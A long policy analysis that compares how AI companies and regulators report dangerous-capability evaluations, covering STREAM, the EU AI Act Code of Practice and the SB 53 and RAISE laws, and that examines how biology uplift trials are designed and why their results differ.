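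STREAM and the Forum disagree about how to report elicitation. STREAM calls for a detailed public account, while the Forum reserves the details for trusted networks. The Forum admits that many experts wanted the details to be public and that it could not find enough consensus. It suggests publishing general principles or the number of hours spent, which would at least help readers distinguish a quick test from a thorough one.

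The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. A company that finds a dangerous ability may publish little more than the overall risk level, whereas some experts want more openness when a company claims its model lacks the ability. Across many tests, readers can start to infer results from missing details, even though the practice is sensible for any single test. Suppose one test in five has a worrying result, and a company withholds the details of 90% of those and, for commercial reasons, 30% of the others. Out of 100 tests, it will withhold the details of 18 worrying results and 24 harmless ones. The chance of a worrying result is then 43% when details are missing, compared with about 3% when they are published. A company could avoid giving this away by deciding before the test what it will publish, but it would then sometimes withhold harmless details too.

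STREAM gives a developer credit for sensitive details missing from its report if the developer shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. This gives readers a way to trust a report with gaps. OpenAI could have done this with the withheld findings of its two pandemic experts, for instance by asking an institute to confirm that the findings supported the published verdict.

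The value of such a statement depends on the access the outsiders had, so it should explain what they saw and whether they checked the developer's work or merely received it. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to withhold approval. SecureBio's arrangement is stronger in one respect, because it has published some of its assessments separately from the developer's report, which lets readers see where the two accounts differ. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also favours giving governments or developers some of the information withheld from the public.

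A checklist cannot protect readers from a company that lies. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Even a complete and well-organised report on those tests would have been false, and only someone with independent access could discover that.

### Europe's quality level

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law associates with "systemic risk", to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such protocols existed when the law came into force in 2024. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in November of that year and proposed four qualities that evaluations should have: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

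The first three reappear in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code for these models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Appendix 3 requires companies that sign the Code to ensure all three:

- For internal validity, companies may point to large enough samples, repeated runs, blind grading or steps to keep test questions out of training data.
- For external validity, they may document how the test environment differs from real use.
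- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company may show it through outside replication or by securely giving the EU's AI Office its data, code and methods.

The Code requires a level of quality, which goes further than requiring disclosure. A company that openly reported a sloppy test would satisfy STREAM but not the Code. However, the Code gives its methods only as examples and sets no minimum sample size or number of runs. One company could repeat a test twice and another fifty times, and both could describe their results as internally valid.

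The Code also leaves out portability, broadly the ease of moving a test from one evaluator or model to another. Portability would have done the most to make results comparable, because two companies can each run a reproducible test and still get results that can't be compared.

The Code is more specific about working conditions. Evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and a qualified evaluator might have a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. SecureBio had about 15 between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. The release schedule therefore allowed less time than the Code suggests, but this does not prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and SecureBio already had its tests.

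Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless a proper search finds none or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. To qualify for the second exception, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the existing one, apart from a negligible margin, on benchmarks that are quick to run but at least state of the art. If a company picked a benchmark on which both models scored near the maximum, a much stronger model could look equally safe, and the company could avoid the duty to hire outside evaluators.

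The public may see little of the resulting work. Signatories have to give the AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations on request, but they publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards. In effect, the Code writes two of the Forum's audiences into law, the public and a trusted audience, which here is the AI Office.

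Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A week earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

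So far the Commission seems to have used its powers mainly to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that critics within the EU had complained about the pace and resources of enforcement.

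### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators can therefore check that version later, which the Forum's voluntary tiers do not guarantee.

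One of the law's findings, reproduced in the safety-rule dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law's duties standardise which subjects a report covers more than the details it must include. Two developers could both summarise a biology assessment without reporting the same settings, or any settings.

SB 53 makes companies follow their own published frameworks, so a promise to run a particular test can become enforceable. This could improve testing, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to five runs of a named benchmark takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate evaluations".

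New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. That would have set a much clearer standard for records than a duty to publish a summary, though it would not have prescribed a method either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and apparently removed this requirement. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

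Proposals in the US Congress could go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that approves or blocks models would need a consistent way to test them, so any of the three bills could lead to a common method even if its text does not contain one.

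### Common paperwork and an undefined "state of the art"

So far, the laws have standardized paperwork more than methods. METR (2025) released a free template for a safety framework under the EU Code, with placeholder sections on topics such as evaluators' qualifications and rigorous evaluation. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single reporting standard that would serve SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code for models that companies use internally before release. Both could save work and make documents easier to compare, but two companies could still report different tests in the same section.

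Common paperwork still has some value because it gives outsiders a list of things to look for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), for example, compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code's requirements. If companies also recorded their settings, someone with access could explain a gap between two scores, as the government institutes did with GSM8K in their 2024 pilot. The summaries that the laws make public will rarely be detailed enough to explain such gaps.

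Europe could get common methods if regulators defined "state of the art" concretely. The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, but it defines that term only as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time. The regulated companies therefore help set the level they have to exceed, and no list specifies that level.

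Mythos 5.1 did better on Anthropic's sequence-design task with 24 hours and extra material than with the usual two hours. Under the Code, companies should match the elicitation skills of likely attackers, which favours the longer test, since an attacker may have weeks. But the same reasoning would favour a test of several weeks, and the Code doesn't specify when a company may stop. Companies should keep a justification for their choice, so two of them could choose different limits and justify them equally carefully.

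Companies keep some of their best elicitation methods from rivals, so a company may fall behind without knowing it. The AI Office, however, can ask every provider for a detailed description of its methods. If it found that most companies ran a test ten times and one ran it twice, it could publish ten as the expected minimum without revealing anyone's prompts. If it wrote to companies privately instead, each would learn only what the Office wanted from that company. The Office has begun to consult on the related question of evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the subject.

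The vague wording also makes enforcement harder. It is easy to prove that a document is missing, but a company accused of weak elicitation can reply that its peers do the same. With 36 people in the evaluation unit, the Commission will probably be tempted to pursue missing documents first, and companies would then have more reason to invest in documents than in tests.

Published minimum requirements for repeated runs, time limits or checks on AI graders would go out of date more slowly than a legal duty to use a particular benchmark, and the AI Office could revise them without changing the law. European standards bodies could also write such requirements, but they usually take years.

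In the meantime, voluntary guidance may gain some legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company could cite the Network's July guide or NIST's draft, and a regulator in Brussels could use either as evidence of what careful evaluators do. But the guide leaves the number of runs to the evaluator's budget, so a company citing it would still have to choose the number.

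## How human uplift studies work, and why their results do not line up

Many capability thresholds concern what a model enables people to do, and human uplift studies measure this most directly. But evaluators have less shared guidance for these studies than for benchmarks. The Network's July guide refers readers to RAND, and STREAM covers them only in an appendix. Since 2024, companies and research groups have run at least half a dozen uplift studies in biology. Their headline results range from a slightly lower success rate with AI to a fourfold gain, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in how the researchers set up the comparison.

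### From recruitment to scoring

The largest public trial of laboratory work took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site tested whether chatbots help beginners with five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

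The researchers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so a "novice" could know some biology without having worked in a laboratory.

All participants first received four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't. Random assignment should roughly even out such differences, so researchers can attribute a large enough gap in results to the AI.

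Some studies have some participants work both with and without AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Ten of them switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next, in a fixed order. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in talent, but the effects of using AI may carry over to the next task. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If the same happened to novices who switched back to working alone, their control scores would be too low and the uplift would look too large.

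Active Site's participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They could use the internet or AI only during sessions, on devices that Active Site supplied. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group, and blocked email and messaging for everyone. Four people in the control group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

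Participants knew which group they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the staff who scored the work did not. Participants handed in samples under coded names, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples. Blind scoring stops graders from favouring one group, but participants who know they have AI may still try harder or expect more, especially when they have a stake in the result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a trial of AI agents that help people reproduce published research, all five participants had co-written the paper, and they worked faster with the agents.

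Active Site's researchers registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards. People who dropped out counted as failures. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, paid for the trial. The Forum wrote in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent advisory board would review the results before publication. Hong and colleagues report that each funder had a representative on that board, although neither had authority over the design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the trial tested, all belong to the Forum, so the board was not entirely independent of them.

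### How the control group changes the headline

Each participant has two possible outcomes: Y(1), the result they would get with AI access, and Y(0), the result they would get without it. Nobody can observe both, because a person can learn a task for the first time only once. Researchers therefore compare group averages. The average effect of AI access is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

which is the mean outcome with AI access minus the mean outcome without it. If the outcome is success or failure, the two means are the success rates p₁ and p₀, and the effect is p₁ − p₀. Researchers often report the success ratio, p₁/p₀, instead. In the Active Site trial, the effect was −1.4 percentage points and the ratio was 0.79.

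The formula describes the effect of having access, however much people use it. In Active Site's AI group, participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and everyone counted equally.

The result also depends on what the control group may use. Suppose that 30% of people succeed at a task with a new AI model, and that three trials compare them with people who have books, the internet or an older AI model, respectively.

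| What the control group uses | Success in the control group | Uplift | Success ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 10% | 20 points | 3 | 3.9 |
| The internet | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| An older AI model | 27% | 3 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Depending on the comparison, a newspaper could truthfully report that the model triples people's chances, raises them by half or hardly helps. The comparison with the internet shows what the model adds to resources that almost everyone has. The comparison with an older model shows only what a new release adds, so it can miss a cumulative increase, even though it may seem the fairest basis for a decision about that release. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, it could find a seemingly harmless increase of three points each time, and the total after five releases would be 15 points.

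Anthropic chose the internet as the baseline for its 2025 trials to compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative. For many people, that alternative is now probably another chatbot. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both had to keep AI summaries out of their control groups' search results, so those groups used a somewhat artificial version of the internet people have at home.

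The odds ratio in the last column is another common measure. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the success ratio, and the gap grows as success becomes more common. If AI raised success from 60% to 90%, the success ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 6.

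In the field's best-known figure, Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 and a gain of about 12 percentage points. All three figures describe a large effect, but 4.16 and Active Site's 0.79 are different measures.

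### What "uplift" refers to

Studies with the same control group may still use "uplift" to mean different things. An AI tutor that improved students' grades would provide uplift under RAND's broad definition, but not under the UK AISI's, which is limited to harmful tasks. OpenAI sometimes uses the word for progress between model versions, a comparison that requires no human participants. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Anthropic shares the UK AISI's focus on dangerous uses but has not defined the term by how it is measured.

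Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview uses "uplift" in three ways. In one trial, uplift was the difference between how well biologists did with the model and how well others did with less help. In another, Anthropic gave the model to all ten participants and had outside experts judge how much it had helped them; the card describes no control group. In a separate red-teaming exercise, specialists questioned the model themselves and rated its uplift from 0 to 4.

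Only the first estimates the average difference between results with and without the model, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. In the other two, experts had to imagine the result without the model, and the Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt that people can do this well. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

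Even in the first trial, the threshold Anthropic set in advance did not depend on the control group. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. If participants with only the internet had done equally well, the model would have met the threshold without providing any uplift.

Anthropic has also moved one of its thresholds away from uplift. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A trial could therefore find a large effect without establishing whether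 a model meets the threshold.

### The studies side by side

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one of the first large uplift studies, compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Anthropic followed with trials in which groups of eight to ten people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for six other developers, apparently because it covers only their more recent models.

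*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with its own employees. For comparison, the table also includes an education trial in which Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied university courses with and without an AI tutor (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

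| Study | Model and date | Participants | Control | Task and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, January 2024 | 50 experts with doctorates, 50 students | Internet | Written answers about biological threats | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Claude, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet | Written plan, up to two days | Notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues |
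| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI's o1, 2025 | 10 employees new to laboratory work | Internet | Three-day laboratory procedure, two attempts | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | Several models, mid-2025 | 153 novices | Internet | Three core laboratory tasks, eight weeks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models, mostly from 2025 | 57 novices | Internet | Biology problems at a computer, up to 13 hours | Accuracy just over 17% with AI, about 5% without |
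| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctoral-level training | Internet, or Claude Opus 4.6 | Written laboratory protocol, 16 hours | 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6; significantly better than internet alone |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | AI tutor built into a course | 2,379 undergraduates | Courses without the tutor | University courses | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor |

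Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both gave novices a choice of leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their results with those of novices who had only the internet. The success ratio was 0.8 in one study and about 3.5 in the other. Better models are unlikely to explain the higher figure, since participants in Active Site's study, which had the lower one, even used versions without safety filters. The studies differed mainly in their tasks. A chatbot can supply most of the answer to a written question, but novices doing lab work still have to handle the pipette themselves.

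Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result shows that AI can make up for a lack of knowledge on a test. It is weaker evidence that novices can replace experts, because experts can use AI too.

One study can produce different results depending on how researchers count success. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, a ratio of 3. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a ratio of 1.3. When the researchers tested whether people had made the intended product, three had succeeded with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least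 this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The choice of whom to count can have a similar effect. In Active Site's cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The second comparison better shows how AI affects people who persist, but it is no longer fully randomized, because having AI may affect who persists.

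Researchers must also decide whether to measure people while they have AI or afterwards. In the trials by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people did better than the control group while AI was helping them and worse once it was gone. Someone assessing whether AI could help an attacker would want the first result, while a teacher would want the second. The tutor trial measured final grades, so a student could have found the tutor useful every week and still learned less. Students with the tutor were also much less active in the online course system.

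People using a model sometimes do worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. In Anthropic's trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors when it worked alone as an agent, while biologists using it averaged 4.3. Uplift studies measure a person and a model together, so they can understate what a user would get by handing the model the whole task.

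Anthropic's trial is also a real case of the control-group example. Participants with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical errors than those with Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 fewer than those with the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 errors. Small groups and different schedules are a more likely explanation than the newer Opus model being less helpful. Each group had only about ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group took part in an earlier trial, where they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

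### What a null result among novices shows

The trial by Hong and colleagues left open whether AI affected the completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

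Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If hardly anyone completes it even with AI, researchers learn little from the completion rate.

Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had forecast that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Whether the trial contradicts their forecast of AI's effect depends on the measure. The forecast implies a success ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval for that ratio. It also implies a difference of 15 percentage points, which the data make very unlikely, since a simple calculation puts the true difference between −9 and +6 points. The difference is usually more useful for judging risk because it shows how many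 more people would succeed with AI.

Active Site's other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated a success ratio of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

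*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and finds that many beginners in the AI group failed one task at a step that requires no manual skill, often after the chatbots had given them bad advice. Some readers of the trial had blamed a lack of practical skill, which a chatbot cannot teach. In that task, 56 people in the AI group had apparently chosen the right materials and only 12 (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested trouble at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones. Only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so up to 41% of them may have managed the practical part.

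The trial also left out much of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on each stage separately, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project. On the other hand, they could not ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined images of their work. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, warns that such trials may underestimate a model because participants are slow to learn how to use it and outsiders may need months to build better tools around it. A null result among beginners with four hours of training is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person who uses AI every day could do.

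### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity writers argue that the trial should have tested people with training, who know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer. They expect AI to make experts more dangerous before it helps novices, so by the time novices succeed in a trial, the warning may come too late. Two past cases lend this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

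The main reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder, a population of 300 million contains 300 such people, while 200,000 biologists with doctorates contain 0.2 on average. The expected number of additional successes in each group is the number who would try multiplied by p₁ − p₀. If AI raised the experts' chance of success from 0% to 100%, it would add 0.2 expected successes, about as many as it would add by raising the novices' chance by 0.07 percentage points.

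This calculation assumes that people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm, that they act alone, and that they would do the same amount of damage. An organised group can recruit an expert, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and an expert's attack would probably be worse. A novice trial with 153 people can miss an effect of several percentage points. It has almost no chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 percentage points, so the null result is compatible with either side's view.

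There is little direct evidence on whether experts or novices gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', but neither gain was statistically significant. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic had the opposite impression, that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this may be partly an illusion, because people find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

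"Expert" also covers very different people. The biologists in Anthropic's trial had doctoral-level training but no experience with weapons. They resemble the people the critics worry about most, who have general skills but lack a specific piece of knowledge. But they only wrote a protocol, and Anthropic stresses that carrying one out would be difficult even for an expert.

METR considers trials with expert teams essential but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is easier to check whether a novice has completed a known procedure than whether an expert team has had a good new idea. Studies of new ideas in this field also need closer oversight, because a successful participant might produce something dangerous.

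### How quickly the results go out of date

METR counted four new frontier model releases during the Active Site trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days, so the models included in "AI access" changed during the trial. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants and coped better with poorly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice without putting new participants in a laboratory, and people might still ignore good advice or fail at the practical steps.

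In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, participants using a 2026 model wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one. The result cannot show how much AI has improved since the Active Site trial, because the participants and the task also changed. Anthropic has since released several newer versions of Mythos. In its exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, it asked participants whether they could have done the work without the model, so they again had to guess at Y(0), the outcome without AI.

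The result from Active Site's control group may stay useful for longer than the result from its AI group. Experts had disagreed about how many beginners could complete such work with only the internet, and the trial measured this rate at 6.6%. That rate has probably changed little since 2025, whereas the AI group's 5.2% came from people using models that developers have since replaced.

The trial nevertheless affected how experts judge the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, though some of that agreement may have come from seeing the other forecasts. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused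 outbreak. At Active Site's control rate, a fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of novices with AI completed the core tasks.

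## What a shared standard for a single uplift study would require

Uplift studies differ so much in their tasks, control groups and measures of success that readers can rarely compare the results. A shared standard would settle some of these choices in advance and require researchers to explain the rest. No such standard exists, but several groups have proposed parts of one since 2025, and medicine has older standards to copy.

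### Where the proposals come from

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, asked people who run uplift studies what goes wrong. They approached 53 experts in July and August 2025 and interviewed 16. Of those 16, 14 worked at US institutions and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The teams behind three of the studies did not expect to publish them, so the interviews reveal some problems that published papers cannot.

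The experts described nine challenges:

- finding a task that can stand in for the real one
- choosing what the control group may use
- recruiting the right people
- allowing for differences in AI skill
- keeping the model the same throughout
- keeping AI help away from the control group
- handling participants' expectations
- documenting a study when parts of it are secret
- applying the results to other models and later years.

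Paskov and colleagues consider only one problem, the changing model, unique to language models. They think remedies from other fields still largely work for problems with tasks, recruitment, documentation and interpretation. The remaining four problems are old, but the usual remedies no longer solve them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers the most detailed response, with 33 guidelines based on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, sound statistics and openness to outside checks. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves a study. They would also be hard to adopt piecemeal, because neglecting one can undermine another. For example, registering a plan in advance gives little protection if researchers then don't report some of the outcomes.

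RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of both uplift studies and benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed practitioners for STREAM's appendix on uplift studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses on harmful tasks and the statistics needed for safety decisions.

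These proposals agree on many points, but they are not independent. Patricia Paskov led both the interviews and RAND's document, and the 33 guidelines draw on both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

Medicine has the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials and the SPIRIT guidelines for what researchers should write down before a trial starts. Both now have versions for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, such as the software version and how people used it, and SPIRIT-AI calls for a plan for handling updates. Uplift researchers could adopt much of this unchanged. But the medical versions were written for trials with a product that stays largely the same, a clinical outcome and an established regulator, and an uplift study may have none of these.

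### A task that stands in for the real one

Researchers cannot ask people to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. It is hard to judge how closely this task resembles the real one. One expert working on a cybersecurity study worried that if the tasks were unrealistic, nobody should care about the uplift. Another pointed out that researchers have to restrict a task to study it, so finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on other routes.

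The proposals agree that researchers should consult specialists, try the task out on a few people first, and state which routes to harm it leaves out. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, put safety first. They doubt that researchers can easily find a task that is both realistic and hard enough, so they suggest starting with a realistic one and making it harder, for example by limiting time or supplying mislabelled materials. But each added obstacle makes the task less realistic.

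Researchers also have to decide whether to test a whole project or its separate steps. If participants start each step afresh, researchers can learn about the fifth step even when participants fail the first. But step-by-step results can make an effect look small. Suppose a project has five steps, people succeed at each 60% of the time, and AI raises this to 70%. If success at one step has no bearing on the next, the chance of finishing the whole project rises from about 8% to 17%. In practice, people who are good at one step are often good at others, so researchers cannot just multiply the rates. They need at least some participants to attempt the whole project.

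Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing some of this judgement with measurement. Researchers would score each task on 18 characteristics, such as complexity and the expertise required, and use the scores to calculate how similar a safe task is to the dangerous one. They would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks.

The idea is promising, but the method is not ready. In the main text, the prediction must explain more than 25% of the variation, which requires a correlation above 0.5, but the appendix sets the threshold at 0.25, which explains only about 6%. With the invented values in the worked example, a safe task has an 88% chance of being a valid substitute, but a completely dissimilar task would have a 68% chance. To validate the method, researchers would also have to measure uplift on the target tasks, which they can do for pairs of safe tasks but not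 for the tasks that worry them most.

### What the control group may use

The same result can be a large uplift or almost none, depending on the control condition. NAAIMES (2026) defines uplift relative to a "status quo" such as the internet, and RAND's definition is similar. These definitions no longer settle what a control group may use, because the status quo for many people now includes a chatbot.

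Paskov and colleagues recommend distinguishing the control condition, which is what the comparison group in one study may use, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing studies or tracking change over time. A developer might give its control group last year's model to learn what a new release adds, and still report the results against a fixed baseline of people with no AI. The experts suggested standard packages of permitted tools for common settings, so that two studies of office work, for example, would allow their control groups the same tools.

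Nobody has settled what those packages should contain, or whether they should include an older AI model. A trial could have two control groups, one with an older model and one without AI, but it would need to recruit more people.

Vaccaro and colleagues would also have the model attempt the task alone. This helps show whether people are contributing anything or just passing on the model's answer. It needs no extra participants, so it should be cheap for computer-based tasks, but a model can't do laboratory work without equipment it can control.

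A smaller disagreement concerns the interface. The 33 guidelines recommend that both groups use the same one, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that the effect of a better layout isn't mistaken for the effect of the model. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer whatever interface people would use in real life, which measures the effect of the product as a whole.

### Participants and their skill with AI

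Would-be attackers do not volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students, professionals or their own employees. Employees of an AI company may be much better with technology than the people the study is meant to represent, and people with a security clearance may know much more about the subject. Cost also affects who is recruited. One expert who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

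The word "novice" is too vague on its own, so the proposals ask researchers to define the people they want to learn about and to describe the people they recruited. Researchers should record participants' knowledge of the subject and experience with AI before assigning them to groups.

The 33 guidelines go further and recommend balancing the groups on both. Random assignment alone often fails to do this in a small trial. If 30% of recruits are heavy AI users and researchers randomly assign 55 people to each group, the share of heavy users will differ between the groups by at least ten percentage points about a quarter of the time. Randomising heavy and light users separately prevents this.

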